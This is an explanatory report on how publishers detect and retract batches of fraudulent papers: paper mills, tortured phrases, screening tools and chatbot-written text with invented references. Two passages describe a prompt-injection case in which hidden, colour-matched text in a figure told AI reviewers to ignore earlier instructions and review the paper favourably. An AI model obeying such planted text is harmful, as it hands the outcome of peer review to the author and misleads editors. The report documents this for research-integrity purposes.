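# How publishers handle batches of questionable papers: editorial checks, reader comments and retraction notices

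## What a retraction is, and why retractions now come in batches

A retraction is a formal statement by a journal that readers should no longer rely on a paper it has published. The paper usually stays online, marked as retracted, and a short retraction notice announces the decision and should give the reason. For most of the history of scholarly journals, retractions were rare and concerned a single paper or a single author's work. Journals now often issue batch retractions, in which they retract dozens, hundreds or even thousands of papers together for a shared cause, such as the same invented reviewers or the same commercial supplier of manuscripts.

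Journals follow a fairly standard procedure for publishing papers. Authors submit a manuscript, which a handling editor either rejects or sends to reviewers. The handling editor is usually a working academic rather than an employee of the publisher, and the reviewers are typically two or three unpaid specialists. After considering their reports, the handling editor accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes, though at some journals a chief editor makes the final decision on the handling editor's advice. The publisher then typesets the accepted paper and puts it online. Reviewers read the manuscript but seldom see the raw data and almost never visit the laboratory, so the procedure depends on authors having done the work they describe. It also depends on reviewers being who they claim to be.

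### What a journal can do about a paper

The published text is the version of record, so by convention journals attach a notice to it rather than silently rewriting it. Most large publishers choose which notice to use by following guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body whose members commit to follow them. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found nine of ten publishers in COPE's directory, though one of them, the Association for Computing Machinery, has enrolled 48 journals but not the rest of its catalogue. COPE issued its first retraction guidelines in 2009 and revised them in 2019 and again in September 2025, when it added a section on batches. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the main reason for the latest revision was systematic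 problems with peer review, such as paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers.

The mildest notice is a correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum. It suits a small error that doesn't change the conclusions or involve misconduct, according to criteria that Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, drew from COPE's guidance in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The article stays published with the correction appended.

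An expression of concern warns readers about possible problems in an article before the facts are settled. COPE advises editors to publish one when the doubts are substantial and credible but the evidence does not yet show whether a correction or a retraction is due, or when an inquiry will take several months. The article stays available, with the warning linked to it. The inquiry may clear the article or lead to a correction or retraction. If it is inconclusive, the warning may stay permanently.

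For a retraction, COPE asks for clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether through fabrication or honest error. Inman's longer list of grounds also includes plagiarism, duplicate publication, unethical research, compromised peer review and unverifiable authorship. Online, the publisher usually changes the title, watermarks the PDF and adds a notice with an explanation, but leaves the text up. *La retractación de artículos científicos*, a Spanish-language overview, explains that when an honest mistake such as a miscalculation alters the results of otherwise sound research, medical journals may retract the paper and publish a corrected version after a new review.

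"Withdrawal" is the slipperiest of the terms. Oppenlaender uses it for an author's request to pull a work before publication, after which the work never enters the record. Elsevier, the largest journal publisher, also applies it to articles in press, which are accepted papers that it has posted online ahead of final publication, and there an editor's decision or an accidental duplication can be the cause. Under its *Article withdrawal* policy the company deletes the text and puts up a page stating that the article has been withdrawn. Readers reach that page only through an outside link, for example from the medical index PubMed; a search on Elsevier's own platform does not find it, according to the help page *What are Withdrawn Articles in Press?*

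Removal, which is rare, takes a published text offline, although the publisher may keep a private copy. The publisher Emerald may remove an article for a breach of ethical codes, such as a violation of a research subject's privacy, for a legal dispute, or for false data that would pose a serious health risk if someone acted on them. Emerald keeps the bibliographic citation where it can, so that a reader who follows an old reference learns that the article existed.

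These labels don't help a reader who finds the paper somewhere other than the publisher's site. In 2024 NISO, the US standards body for publishing and libraries, published *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern*, which gives technical guidance on passing the labels on to indexes and libraries.

### Correction and blame

According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), journals should retract papers to keep the published record reliable and "not to punish the authors", since unreliable content can come from honest error as well as from misconduct. The US National Academies took the same position in November 2026, when a committee of experts concluded in *Corrections and Retractions* that editors should judge whether a paper is reliable, and that universities should separately judge intent and culpability. The committee also wanted correction to lose its stigma.

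The academies soon followed their own advice when they postponed the committee's report by five days because some references gave authors' first names wrongly. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff had added references after the main round of checking, and nobody had verified them. The works cited were real and supported the text. The academies corrected the names and apologised.

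Few researchers take the correction of their own work so calmly. The committee's chair, the cell biologist Randy Schekman, described a huge psychological barrier for authors who need to correct an innocent mistake, according to a Chinese news report by 文 (2026), *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*. One reason for the barrier is that a colleague who sees a retraction notice and suspects misconduct will be right more often than not. Bradford reports in *Rising Retraction Rates* that misconduct, broadly defined to include other ethical violations, accounted for 60 percent of retractions as of April 2026. Another reason is that universities count papers when they award degrees and promotions, so a retraction takes away a paper that has already earned its author a reward.

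People inside the system also talk about retraction as a penalty. An editor-in-chief, writing in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, calls it "the nuclear option". *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the formal punishments available to science, next to fines from funders and dismissal by universities. Some of the accepted grounds for retraction also concern conduct more than content; a plagiarised paper, for example, may be accurate. COPE's principle therefore works better as an instruction to editors than as a description of what authors go through. Editors are to ask whether the paper can stand, not what its authors deserve. The principle describes authors' experience even less well when papers are retracted in a batch, because an author who knew nothing of the manipulation can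 lose a paper along with everyone else.

### Counting retractions

Most of what is known about the scale of retraction comes from a database built by Retraction Watch, a news site that has reported on retractions since 2010. The database opened to the public in October 2018 with more than 18,000 papers, as Taylor reported at the time in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*. Crossref, the non-profit organisation that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the database in 2023 and made the data openly available.

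The database's curators give each entry one or more reasons from a vocabulary of 111 codes. Some are narrow ("Plagiarism of Image"), and some describe procedure more than cause ("Investigation by Journal/Publisher"). A single paper can have several codes, for example if it was machine-written, had irrelevant citations and passed through manipulated review. The share of retractions attributed to a given cause therefore depends on how the analyst sorted the codes. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, the publisher MDPI classified each retraction of 2025 by the most serious breach it could identify and attributed 43 percent to compromised peer review or paper mills.

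Annual totals look firmer but need some care too. The figure that most writers quote for 2023 is "more than 10,000", a record, which goes back to a count that the journal *Nature* published before the year was over. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, who worked from notices on journals' own websites, arrived at over 14,000 notices for 2023, over 10,000 for 2024 and over 9,000 for 2025. The Spanish database RetractBASE has lower numbers. RetractBASE's *2025 insights* gives 6,844 notices for 2025, down 18.5 percent on the year before, with a warning that some may not have reached the databases yet. (The same document puts a fall from 3,715 retracted articles to 1,473 at 151 percent. The correct figure is 60.)

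Retraction totals differ partly because some count articles and others count notices, and one notice can cover many articles. For the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*, RetractBASE lists 1,293 retracted articles but only 515 notices. Yearly totals also differ because some use the date of the notice and others use the date of the original paper. About 12,000 papers published in 2022 have since been retracted, more than for any other publication year so far.

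As a rough check, the Retraction Watch Database held more than 55,000 retractions in February 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025) and more than 63,000 the following January (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). The increase of about 8,000 in under eleven months may include older notices, and a small share of entries are corrections or expressions of concern. Together, the counts suggest that retractions peaked in 2023 and then ran at roughly 7,000 to 10,000 a year. Retractions are still rare. Zhou and colleagues found about 12 for every 10,000 papers published between 2000 and 2024.

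Over the longer term, Richardson and colleagues calculated that the number of retracted papers has doubled every 3.3 years, while the number of publications doubles every 15. The rise could reflect more fraud or more searching. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, leans towards more searching and compares it to cancer screening, which finds cases that would otherwise go unnoticed. Richardson and colleagues concede that changes in detection could produce a false trend, so the doubling time is a poor measure of how fast fraud is growing.

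### From single authors to batches

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, has 164 retracted articles in RetractBASE. His case is an example of the older kind of mass retraction, in which many papers by one person are retracted. An early analysis of the Retraction Watch Database, summarised by BioEdge (2025), found that about 500 authors accounted for a quarter of all retractions. Boldt's total is larger than many batches, but the two kinds of mass retraction differ in how the papers are linked. In a case like his, an investigator can follow the author's name from one doubtful paper to the next, across journals. Papers in a batch are linked by a guest editor, a set of false reviewers or a supplier. Their authors may never have heard of one another, so a search by author will not reveal the link.

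Conference papers were among the first to be retracted in large batches. Richardson and colleagues count 45 conferences of the engineering society IEEE, held between 2009 and 2011, at which more than a tenth of the published papers were later retracted. In journals, the turning point came with fake reviewers. Many submission systems let authors suggest reviewers, and some authors, or agents working for them, supplied email addresses they controlled and wrote the reviews themselves. In July 2014 Sage retracted 60 papers from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* because of a ring of this kind. BioMed Central retracted 43 in March 2015, and Springer retracted 64 from ten journals that August. BioMed Central suspected that outside agencies offering authors help with language and submission had arranged some of the fake reviews.

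Those numbers are small compared with 2023, when Hindawi, a subsidiary of Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 papers. Using database records up to March 2024, Richardson and colleagues found that journals now publish retraction notices mainly in batches of more than ten. They grouped notices by when they appeared, which does not prove that the notices in a batch share a cause. The notices from the journal *PLOS ONE* did, however, fit the expectation that notices issued together have related reasons. Hindawi's retractions must strongly affect the result, because the records end soon after them.

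Batch retractions have continued at other publishers since Hindawi's. The Elsevier journal *Heliyon* retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 in 2024. In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers during an investigation into suspected paper mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

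Paper mills are a major reason questionable papers come in batches. A mill sells finished manuscripts, or authorship on a manuscript, to people who need publications for a degree or a job. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, in which 46.7 percent admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. Some publishers estimate that as many as one in seven of their submissions come from mills.

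Customers who buy a manuscript also need it to appear in a journal that their employer recognises, and brokers sell that service. Richardson and colleagues followed one such business, the Academic Research and Development Association, through archived copies of its website. In January 2018 it listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee publication, and in March 2024 it listed 86. When Scopus, a large index of journals, dropped a group of these titles, they disappeared from the website and others replaced them. Scopus later dropped a third of its journals that were on the 2020 list (13 of 39), compared with 0.5 percent of all the journals it covered.

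A business of this kind has an incentive to work in bulk. Richardson and colleagues took 2,213 papers that readers had flagged for duplicated images, linked those that shared an image, and sorted the resulting network into clusters. In nearly every cluster, the papers had appeared within a far shorter period and with far fewer publishers than would be expected by chance. The researchers infer that a mill draws on a fixed stock of images and places the resulting papers together, with help from someone who controls decisions at the journal. This inference is indirect, because they did not observe a mill at work. But it is consistent with retractions now arriving in batches, and it gives an editor who confirms one fabricated paper good reason to check others the journal published around the same time.

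## What fabricated, machine-generated and plagiarised papers look like

A paper mill earns more the faster it produces manuscripts, so it reuses what it can, including old photographs and templates with a blank for the name of a gene. An individual author who fakes a paper takes similar shortcuts. Most of these shortcuts leave traces that an attentive reader or software can find. A few traces are enough to prove that a paper is fake, but most show only that it needs a closer look.

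### Invented data and reused images

Numbers from an experiment that never took place are easy to make up, but photographs of cells, or of protein bands on a gel, are harder to fake, so forgers tend to crop, rotate or relabel an existing picture. The same image then appears as the result of two different experiments. In July and August 2026 the materials science journal *Ceramics International* retracted 56 papers for reasons that included overlapping images, doubts about data and "suspicious" changes in authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026). An outside expert in the field had asked for more than 50 of the retractions.

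A duplicated image is strong evidence that at least one figure is wrong, because two specimens do not have the same specks and scratches. It is weaker evidence of fraud, since an author with hundreds of image files can insert the wrong one by mistake. An accident is hard to believe when teams that have never worked together publish the same picture, as in the clusters that Richardson and colleagues mapped.

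Image generators remove this trace, because a newly generated picture has no original to match. Early generators left cruder signs. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes how a diagram of a rat with absurd genitals and labels such as "dissiliced" and "testtomcels" got past several reviewers. Generators have improved a good deal since, and readers can no longer count on misspelt labels to spot a generated image.

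Other signs are in technical details that few readers check. Many genetics experiments use a short nucleotide sequence designed to bind to the gene under study. The paper prints the sequence, so anyone can look it up in a public database and see whether it matches that gene. Readers can also check cell lines, the laboratory-grown cells used in much cancer research, against lists of lines known to be mislabelled. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, treat wrong sequences and cell lines as warning signs, but point out that honest laboratories make the same mistakes.

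Invented numbers are the hardest to catch because reviewers seldom see the raw data. Simple arithmetic sometimes helps. Suppose a paper reports that 20 patients rated their pain in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and that the average was 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible with whole numbers. A typing error or a patient who dropped out could explain the mismatch. To find out, the reader has to ask for the data, which may not exist if the author invented the study.

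### Copied text and tortured phrases

Journals run manuscripts through plagiarism checkers, which look for strings of words that match published text. A plagiarist can get round them with paraphrasing software that replaces words with synonyms. In Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuths use ‘tortured phrases’ to find research fraud*, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac says the people who write these papers usually have to deliver quickly, so they find five or six relevant papers, copy the abstracts and put them through the software. Because the software doesn't treat a technical term as a unit, it changes "breast cancer" into "bosom peril" and "kidney failure" into "kidney disappointment".

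Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov named these substitutes in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They found the first examples by chance, searched for papers containing them, and found more examples in those papers. They began with computer science, where "artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", and the naïve Bayes classifier, a standard statistical method, had become "credulous Bayes". On 25 May 2021 they searched for 30 such phrases in Dimensions, a search engine that covers the full text of scholarly papers. The Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches.

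The three then looked at 1,078 of the journal's articles. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021, and large groups of papers had almost identical dates of submission, revision and acceptance. They said they had no proof of wrongdoing and called on others to investigate. By September 2026 the journal had retracted 388 of its 409 papers with tortured phrases, according to *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, a table on the Problematic Paper Screener, the website Cabanac runs to track suspect papers.

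*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay on the state of research in data visualisation, rules out weak English as the source of these phrases, while Cabanac allows that poor English or autocorrect may explain some cases. The essay is more convincing for a paper with many such phrases, because people who learn a field in a second language learn its technical terms from English papers, and these authors cite papers that use the normal terms. A single phrase is less conclusive. "Enormous information", for example, is a tortured version of "big data", but it can also be an ordinary pair of words.

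Several tortured phrases in one paper are therefore good evidence that software reworded the text, but not of whose text it was. Authors might have reworded their own earlier work. They might also have padded a real study with borrowed paragraphs, as Cabanac and colleagues believe some did. Even if the experiments were real, an engineer cannot safely rely on a paper that reports a "mean square blunder".

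Conference proceedings contain many such papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing, which belongs to the British Institute of Physics, had retracted nearly 100 papers from three proceedings series after somebody flagged them for tortured phrases. The report's figures for the three series (29, 8 and 43) add up to only 80. One paper used "savvy lattices" for smart grids and "shrewd homes" for smart homes.

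In 2022, IOP had retracted a larger batch of 350 papers from two conferences held the previous year. Tortured phrases had led an outsider to look at those papers too, but IOP gave a broader reason for retracting them. Its investigation had found "systematic manipulation of the publication process" and heavy citation manipulation, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022).

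### SCIgen and the Problematic Paper Screener

The idea of searching for telltale phrases came from an older kind of fake. In 2005, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that produces spoof computer science papers. It uses a grammar, a set of sentence patterns with slots and a list of words or further patterns that can fill each slot. The program fills the slots at random until none is left. The result is a meaningless paper with a title, an abstract, graphs, references and grammatical sentences.

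People first used such programs to embarrass journals and conferences with lax review. Others then used them to gain a publication or add citations to their own work. In 2014 Springer and IEEE retracted more than 100 computer-generated papers, and the following year Springer released free software for detecting them, written by Cabanac's colleague Cyril Labbé. IOP still had to retract five more in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021). Such papers were always rare, though, and one estimate that Cabanac and colleagues cite is about four per million published.

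The program SCIgen leaves the most reliable trace because anyone can read its grammar. If a paper contains several fixed strings from that grammar, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done", SCIgen almost certainly generated it. In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) extended the search for such strings to other faults. They call each telltale string a fingerprint.

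The Screener sends the fingerprints to Dimensions as search queries and collects the papers that match. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a query can also match several words within a span of five, to catch variants with an extra word in the middle. Readers propose new phrases, and the administrators add those that seem unlikely to produce false alarms.

According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector*, a paper goes on the public list only if it has at least five tortured phrases, or one with no innocent reading, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Only 3 percent of the papers with at least one tortured phrase meet this standard. A person then reads the paper, judges whether it is problematic or genuine, and can post the evidence on PubPeer, a website for public comments on published papers. Even obvious matches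 need this check. The essay *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* predicts that the Screener will flag it because it quotes so many of the phrases.

Human readers have struggled to keep pace with the Screener. In October 2021 it used 276 tortured phrases and listed 2,088 suspect papers of all kinds. Users had classified 744 of them as problematic and had yet to assess the other 1,344. By January 2025 it was searching 130 million papers every week with nine detectors, one of which looks for papers that cite retracted work. Cabanac (2025) reported in *Problematic Paper Screener* that it had found nearly 19,000 papers with five or more tortured phrases.

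One IEEE conference, held in Ethiopia in January 2024, gives an idea of how reliable the Screener's list is. Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac, in *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct*, found 260 nonsensical papers in its proceedings, averaging 11 tortured phrases each. By February 2025 IEEE had attached an expression of concern to 15 of them. The three researchers conceded that some papers on the Screener's list might be false positives or have only minor faults. By September 2026 the Screener listed 418 papers from the conference, and IEEE had retracted all of them. This means IEEE found no paper it wanted to defend, but the retractions are not independent proof, because IEEE started from the same phrases.

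### Text from language models

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT can reword a stolen paragraph without producing tortured phrases. It can also write a paper from a short instruction. The clearest signs of its use are phrases that careless authors copied from the chatbot by mistake, such as "Regenerate response", the label on a button below its answer, or an apology that begins "As an AI language model". By January 2025 the Screener had found more than 70 published papers with phrases like these. Cabanac calls them the "tip of the tip of the iceberg", because such phrases are published only when neither the author nor anyone at the journal reads the pasted text.

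Such a phrase proves that a chatbot wrote at least that sentence, but not who wrote the rest or whether the study is real. A recent variant is more incriminating because it shows intent. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how the sleuth Nick Brown found text inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, telling AI reviewers to ignore their earlier instructions and review the paper favourably. The publisher has now retracted the paper, which appeared in a biomechanics journal.

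A plagiarist who uses a language model with a little care leaves no odd phrases. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, discovered one such case only because the plagiarised version cited her. It was a fluent rewrite of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. None of the six authors listed on the rewrite existed, although three supposedly worked at the same universities as O'Brien and her co-authors. The copying showed in the argument, which only somebody who knew the original could have recognised.

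Editors can also blame the wrong software for tortured phrases. Early in 2026 the publisher Sage corrected a retraction notice for a paper on coronary artery plaques, seemingly because the editors had overlooked how long such phrases have existed. The paper used "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance" and dated from February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared.

Many researchers openly use AI for their writing. In a 2023 *Nature* survey of about 1,600 scientists, roughly 30 percent said they had used it to help write manuscripts. Publishers commonly allow this if authors disclose it, so a researcher who discloses using a chatbot to correct the English of a real study has done nothing wrong. Not disclosing this breaks the journal's rules but does not affect the findings. An author who has the chatbot supply the results has fabricated data, even if they disclose it. The finished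 prose may look the same in all these cases.

In early 2025 the Springer Nature journal *Neurosurgical Review* retracted more than 100 papers, mostly commentaries and letters, because their text showed strong signs of a language model that the authors had not disclosed. Commentaries suit this kind of production. They need no data and no ethics approval, yet they count as publications on a CV. They are also an awkward case for the distinction between writing and content, because a commentary consists of little except its author's opinion. If a chatbot supplied the opinion, there is no study underneath for the editor to save. (Whether undisclosed AI use is a sufficient ground for retraction in general is a matter for publishers' policies.)

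### References to works that do not exist

Language models also invent references. Because references have a predictable form, a model can combine a real researcher, a real journal and a likely title into a work that nobody wrote. In September 2026 an ecologist reading a chapter on restoring biodiversity to former industrial land, in a 2024 Wiley book, tried to find a study on rewilding that it cited. The study, supposedly published in the journal *Ambio* in 2020, did not exist. She checked the other references and found at least eight that were invented, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026). She wrote to Wiley on 7 September and received only an automated reply, but the company later told Retraction Watch that it was investigating.

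Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, made a similar discovery when a colleague could not find two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. She opened the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different articles there. This check is quick and close to conclusive, but a wrong year or an abbreviated title in a reference can make a real work look invented.

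Retraction Watch also reported on an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones in nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in about two years.

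*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) covered a wider range of fields, with 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from preprint servers and an open archive of biomedical papers. It estimated at least 146,932 invented references in 2025. These were spread thinly over many papers, and were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. They disproportionately credited researchers who were already prominent. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

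Invented references also appear in papers by machine-learning researchers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, had accepted for its 2025 meeting. That is around 1 percent of the accepted papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding invented references, but others could look them up.

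An invented reference proves that no author read the cited work. A person may still have written the paper, since Cabanac and colleagues were already finding citations of non-existent literature in 2021, and the research may still be sound, though readers have less reason to trust it. The number of invented references and their role in the paper matter. Two in a long list might come from carelessly tidying the list with a chatbot. In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were invented or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked them to explain and retracted the editorial on 12 November, after their answers did not resolve the matter.

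On 28 November 2026 Retraction Watch linked to a report headlined "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That is plausible, because newer models can search the literature before they cite it, and publishers can match reference lists against databases automatically. But a paper can take a year or more to go from draft to print, so invented references will probably keep appearing for some time after authors stop producing them, and those in published papers will stay there until someone corrects them. Fabricated studies would also be harder to spot without invented references, which are one of the few signs of careless machine writing that anyone can check without special knowledge.

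### Formulaic papers from public datasets

Some questionable papers contain no invented data or copied text, and perhaps no false statements. Many use data from NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which interviews and examines thousands of people and puts the results online for anyone to use. The dataset has hundreds of variables. An author picks one possible cause, such as a vitamin level, and one disease, runs a standard analysis and reports whether the two are associated. To produce another paper, the author only has to pick a different pair, and a language model can write the text around the numbers.

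Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, found 341 formulaic papers. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 190 between January and early October 2024. In October 2026 Retraction Watch linked to a report that AI was flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research.

The problem with these papers becomes clear when one counts the analyses together. By the usual standard, a test of two unrelated variables has a one in twenty chance of falsely showing a link. An author who tests 100 unrelated pairs can expect about five such results, and can write five papers in which every number is correct but the other 95 pairs are not mentioned. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each tied depression to a single factor. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the 28 links remained statistically significant.

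Papers of this type can be recognised as a group by their near-identical titles and methods, with one variable changed from paper to paper. This pattern is weak evidence against any single paper, because an honest researcher with a good reason to study one vitamin and one disease would use the same dataset and method. An editor might look for a reason behind the choice of variables, or ask why the paper uses only some years of the survey. Neither check is likely to produce the clear evidence that COPE asks for before a retraction, so these papers are easier to reject at submission than to retract later.

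### A machine-learning screen for cancer research

Templates also leave statistical patterns that a human reader can't pin to any one phrase. Scancar and colleagues used these patterns to look for paper mill products in cancer research. They trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch Database attributes to paper mills and 2,202 papers that they presumed to be genuine. The model learned to distinguish the two groups. It scores each sentence and uses the average score to decide whether to flag the paper.

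Genuine papers were hard to choose because nobody can certify that thousands of papers are genuine. The researchers took a third from Norway, Sweden and Finland, where the database shows no paper mill retractions in cancer research, and another third from four prestigious journals. Most of the mill papers had Chinese authors, so the model might just have learned to recognise Chinese scientists' English. To guard against this, they added 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 by Chinese authors in the same four journals.

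They tested the model on 551 papers held out of training. It caught 87 percent of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the genuine ones. A second test used 3,094 papers that sleuths had listed for manipulated images and a similar number of presumed genuine papers. The model again caught 87 percent, and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the presumed genuine papers. It also flagged 72 percent of 873 cancer papers that earlier studies had singled out for wrong nucleotide sequences or cell lines. The model was not given that information, so this result is good evidence that it detects more than features peculiar to the retracted papers it was trained on.

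The researchers then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87 percent. The share rose from about 1 percent in the early 2000s to more than 15 percent in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10 percent in 2022. The model flagged 36 percent of papers with a first author in China and 2 percent of those with a first author in the United States.

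These figures for China are less certain than the test errors suggest. Scancar and colleagues are reassured that the model raised very few false alarms and that 90 percent of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, which does not look like prejudice against Chinese authors. But Chinese papers made up 47 percent of the test material, and mill papers made up half of it. If about one genuine paper in twenty was Chinese, as in the training set, then close to nine in ten of the mill papers were Chinese, and chance alone would produce roughly the same share among the misses. The tests also contained so few honest Chinese papers that false alarms about them could hardly show up. The training set had no honest papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals in middling journals, where most of the doubt lies. The researchers acknowledge that some risk of bias remains, and they describe a flag as a statistical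 signal that calls for human judgment.

### Why a flag is only a reason to look

Even when a screen classifies most papers correctly, most of the papers it flags can be honest. In an invented example, a publisher has 10,000 papers, of which 500 (5 percent) come from paper mills. A screen catches 90 percent of the mill papers, or 450, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones, or 475.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
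|---|---|---|---|
| Mill papers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest papers | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The screen flags 925 papers, of which fewer than half (450) are from paper mills. It flags only a small share of honest papers, but there are 19 times as many honest papers as mill papers. A publisher that retracted every flagged paper would retract 475 honest ones.

Scancar and colleagues did the same calculation for their own model. If a tenth of cancer papers came from mills, about 30 percent of the model's flags would be false at the error rates from their first test, and only about 10 percent at the lower false alarm rate from their second. The share of false flags rises when mill papers are rarer. If mills accounted for just 3 percent of papers, an earlier estimate for biomedicine as a whole, about 60 percent of flags would be false at the first test's error rates.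 This uncertainty affects the trend over time less than it affects a verdict on any one paper, so the study is more useful for estimating the size of the problem than for deciding what to retract. Three journals are nevertheless trying the model on submissions, with people making every decision.

The same arithmetic applies to software that claims to recognise AI-written text, and there is often less information about its errors. When OpenAI released a detector for its early model GPT-2, it reported an accuracy of about 95 percent without saying how the errors divided between false alarms and misses. Cabanac and colleagues complained about this but still used the detector to compare sets of papers. They ran it on abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and several other sets, and compared the shares it marked as synthetic. False alarms should affect all the sets to a similar degree,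 so a much higher share in one journal suggests that it contains more synthetic text, even if no single result can be trusted.

Even a perfect detector's result would be weak grounds for retracting a paper. It would show that a machine produced the wording, which many journals permit, but not whether the experiment described took place. Labbé, who has spent years building detectors, told an interviewer in SciencePOD's *detecting fraud in scientific publications* that knowing ChatGPT wrote a text is "in itself, of no use", and that one has to find out whether the science is good. For an editor, that means asking the authors for their raw data, seeing whether they can explain their paper, and looking up the references.

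## Why editors and reviewers let such papers through

Few journals ask for raw data or look up the references before they accept a paper. Reviewers rely on what the authors have written, and the handling editor relies on the reviewers' reports. Many fabricated papers get through because nobody who handles them has the means to recognise them, and others because the editor is working with the authors. An honest editor may only need more time and better tools, but a publisher has to find and remove a dishonest one. It is often hard to tell from outside which kind of editor accepted a given paper.

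### What reviewers see

A reviewer receives the text, figures and tables, and judges whether the methods suit the question and the conclusions follow from the results. A careful forger can invent an experiment that meets both requirements. According to *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), a report by a working group of two international mathematical organisations, false results are more common in other sciences than in mathematics because readers have to take experiments, fieldwork and surveys on trust.

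A forger may not even need a dataset, because reviewers may not ask to see one. An academic journal published a hoax study with invented numbers, which claimed that right-wing money puts pressure on university staff. *Journal publishes then retracts hoax study claiming right wing money pressures faculty*, from the conservative US news site The College Fix, quotes the hoaxer as saying that "No one asked to see the raw data during the review process", so none was ever made up. The hoaxer added that the statistical model was the wrong kind and contained an error, and that the tables made no sense. Hoaxers like to make a journal look foolish, but if this account is right, the reviewers also missed faults that were visible in the paper.

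Invented references are also visible in the manuscript. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature paper did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Reviewers tend to check a reference list for important works that are missing and have little reason to look up those it includes. A few searches would have exposed this paper, so the failure was due more to habit than to a lack of access to the evidence.

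Some reviewers now give the manuscript to a chatbot, or at least some authors expect them to. Nick Brown found instructions hidden inside a figure telling AI reviewers to be favourable, which would have no purpose otherwise. If a chatbot follows them, the author has in effect decided the outcome of the review. A chatbot can check a manuscript's logic and arithmetic, perhaps more thoroughly than a tired reviewer, but it is no better able to check what happened in the laboratory.

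One remedy is to make authors share their data. In a 2025 editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, which the health information forum HIFA excerpted, Lumbard and Routledge called data transparency a frontline defence against misconduct. A data file gives a suspicious reader much more to test, because thousands of individual values are harder to fake convincingly than a handful of summary figures. It does not prove that anyone did the work, since a forger can invent a spreadsheet too.

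### Editors who work with the authors

The handling editor chooses the reviewers, so an author who can influence the choice of editor has considerable influence over the decision. The review rings of 2014 and 2015 supplied false email addresses for reviewers. Journals can prevent this by checking who owns each address, but the check won't detect a real reviewer or editor who is a friend of the authors.

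At *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, authors can recommend an editor as well. The journal supposedly assigns editors at random. But most manuscripts have trouble finding an editor at all, as Richardson and colleagues point out, so an author who names one has a fair chance of getting that person. (One of them, Luís Amaral, has been an editor there.)

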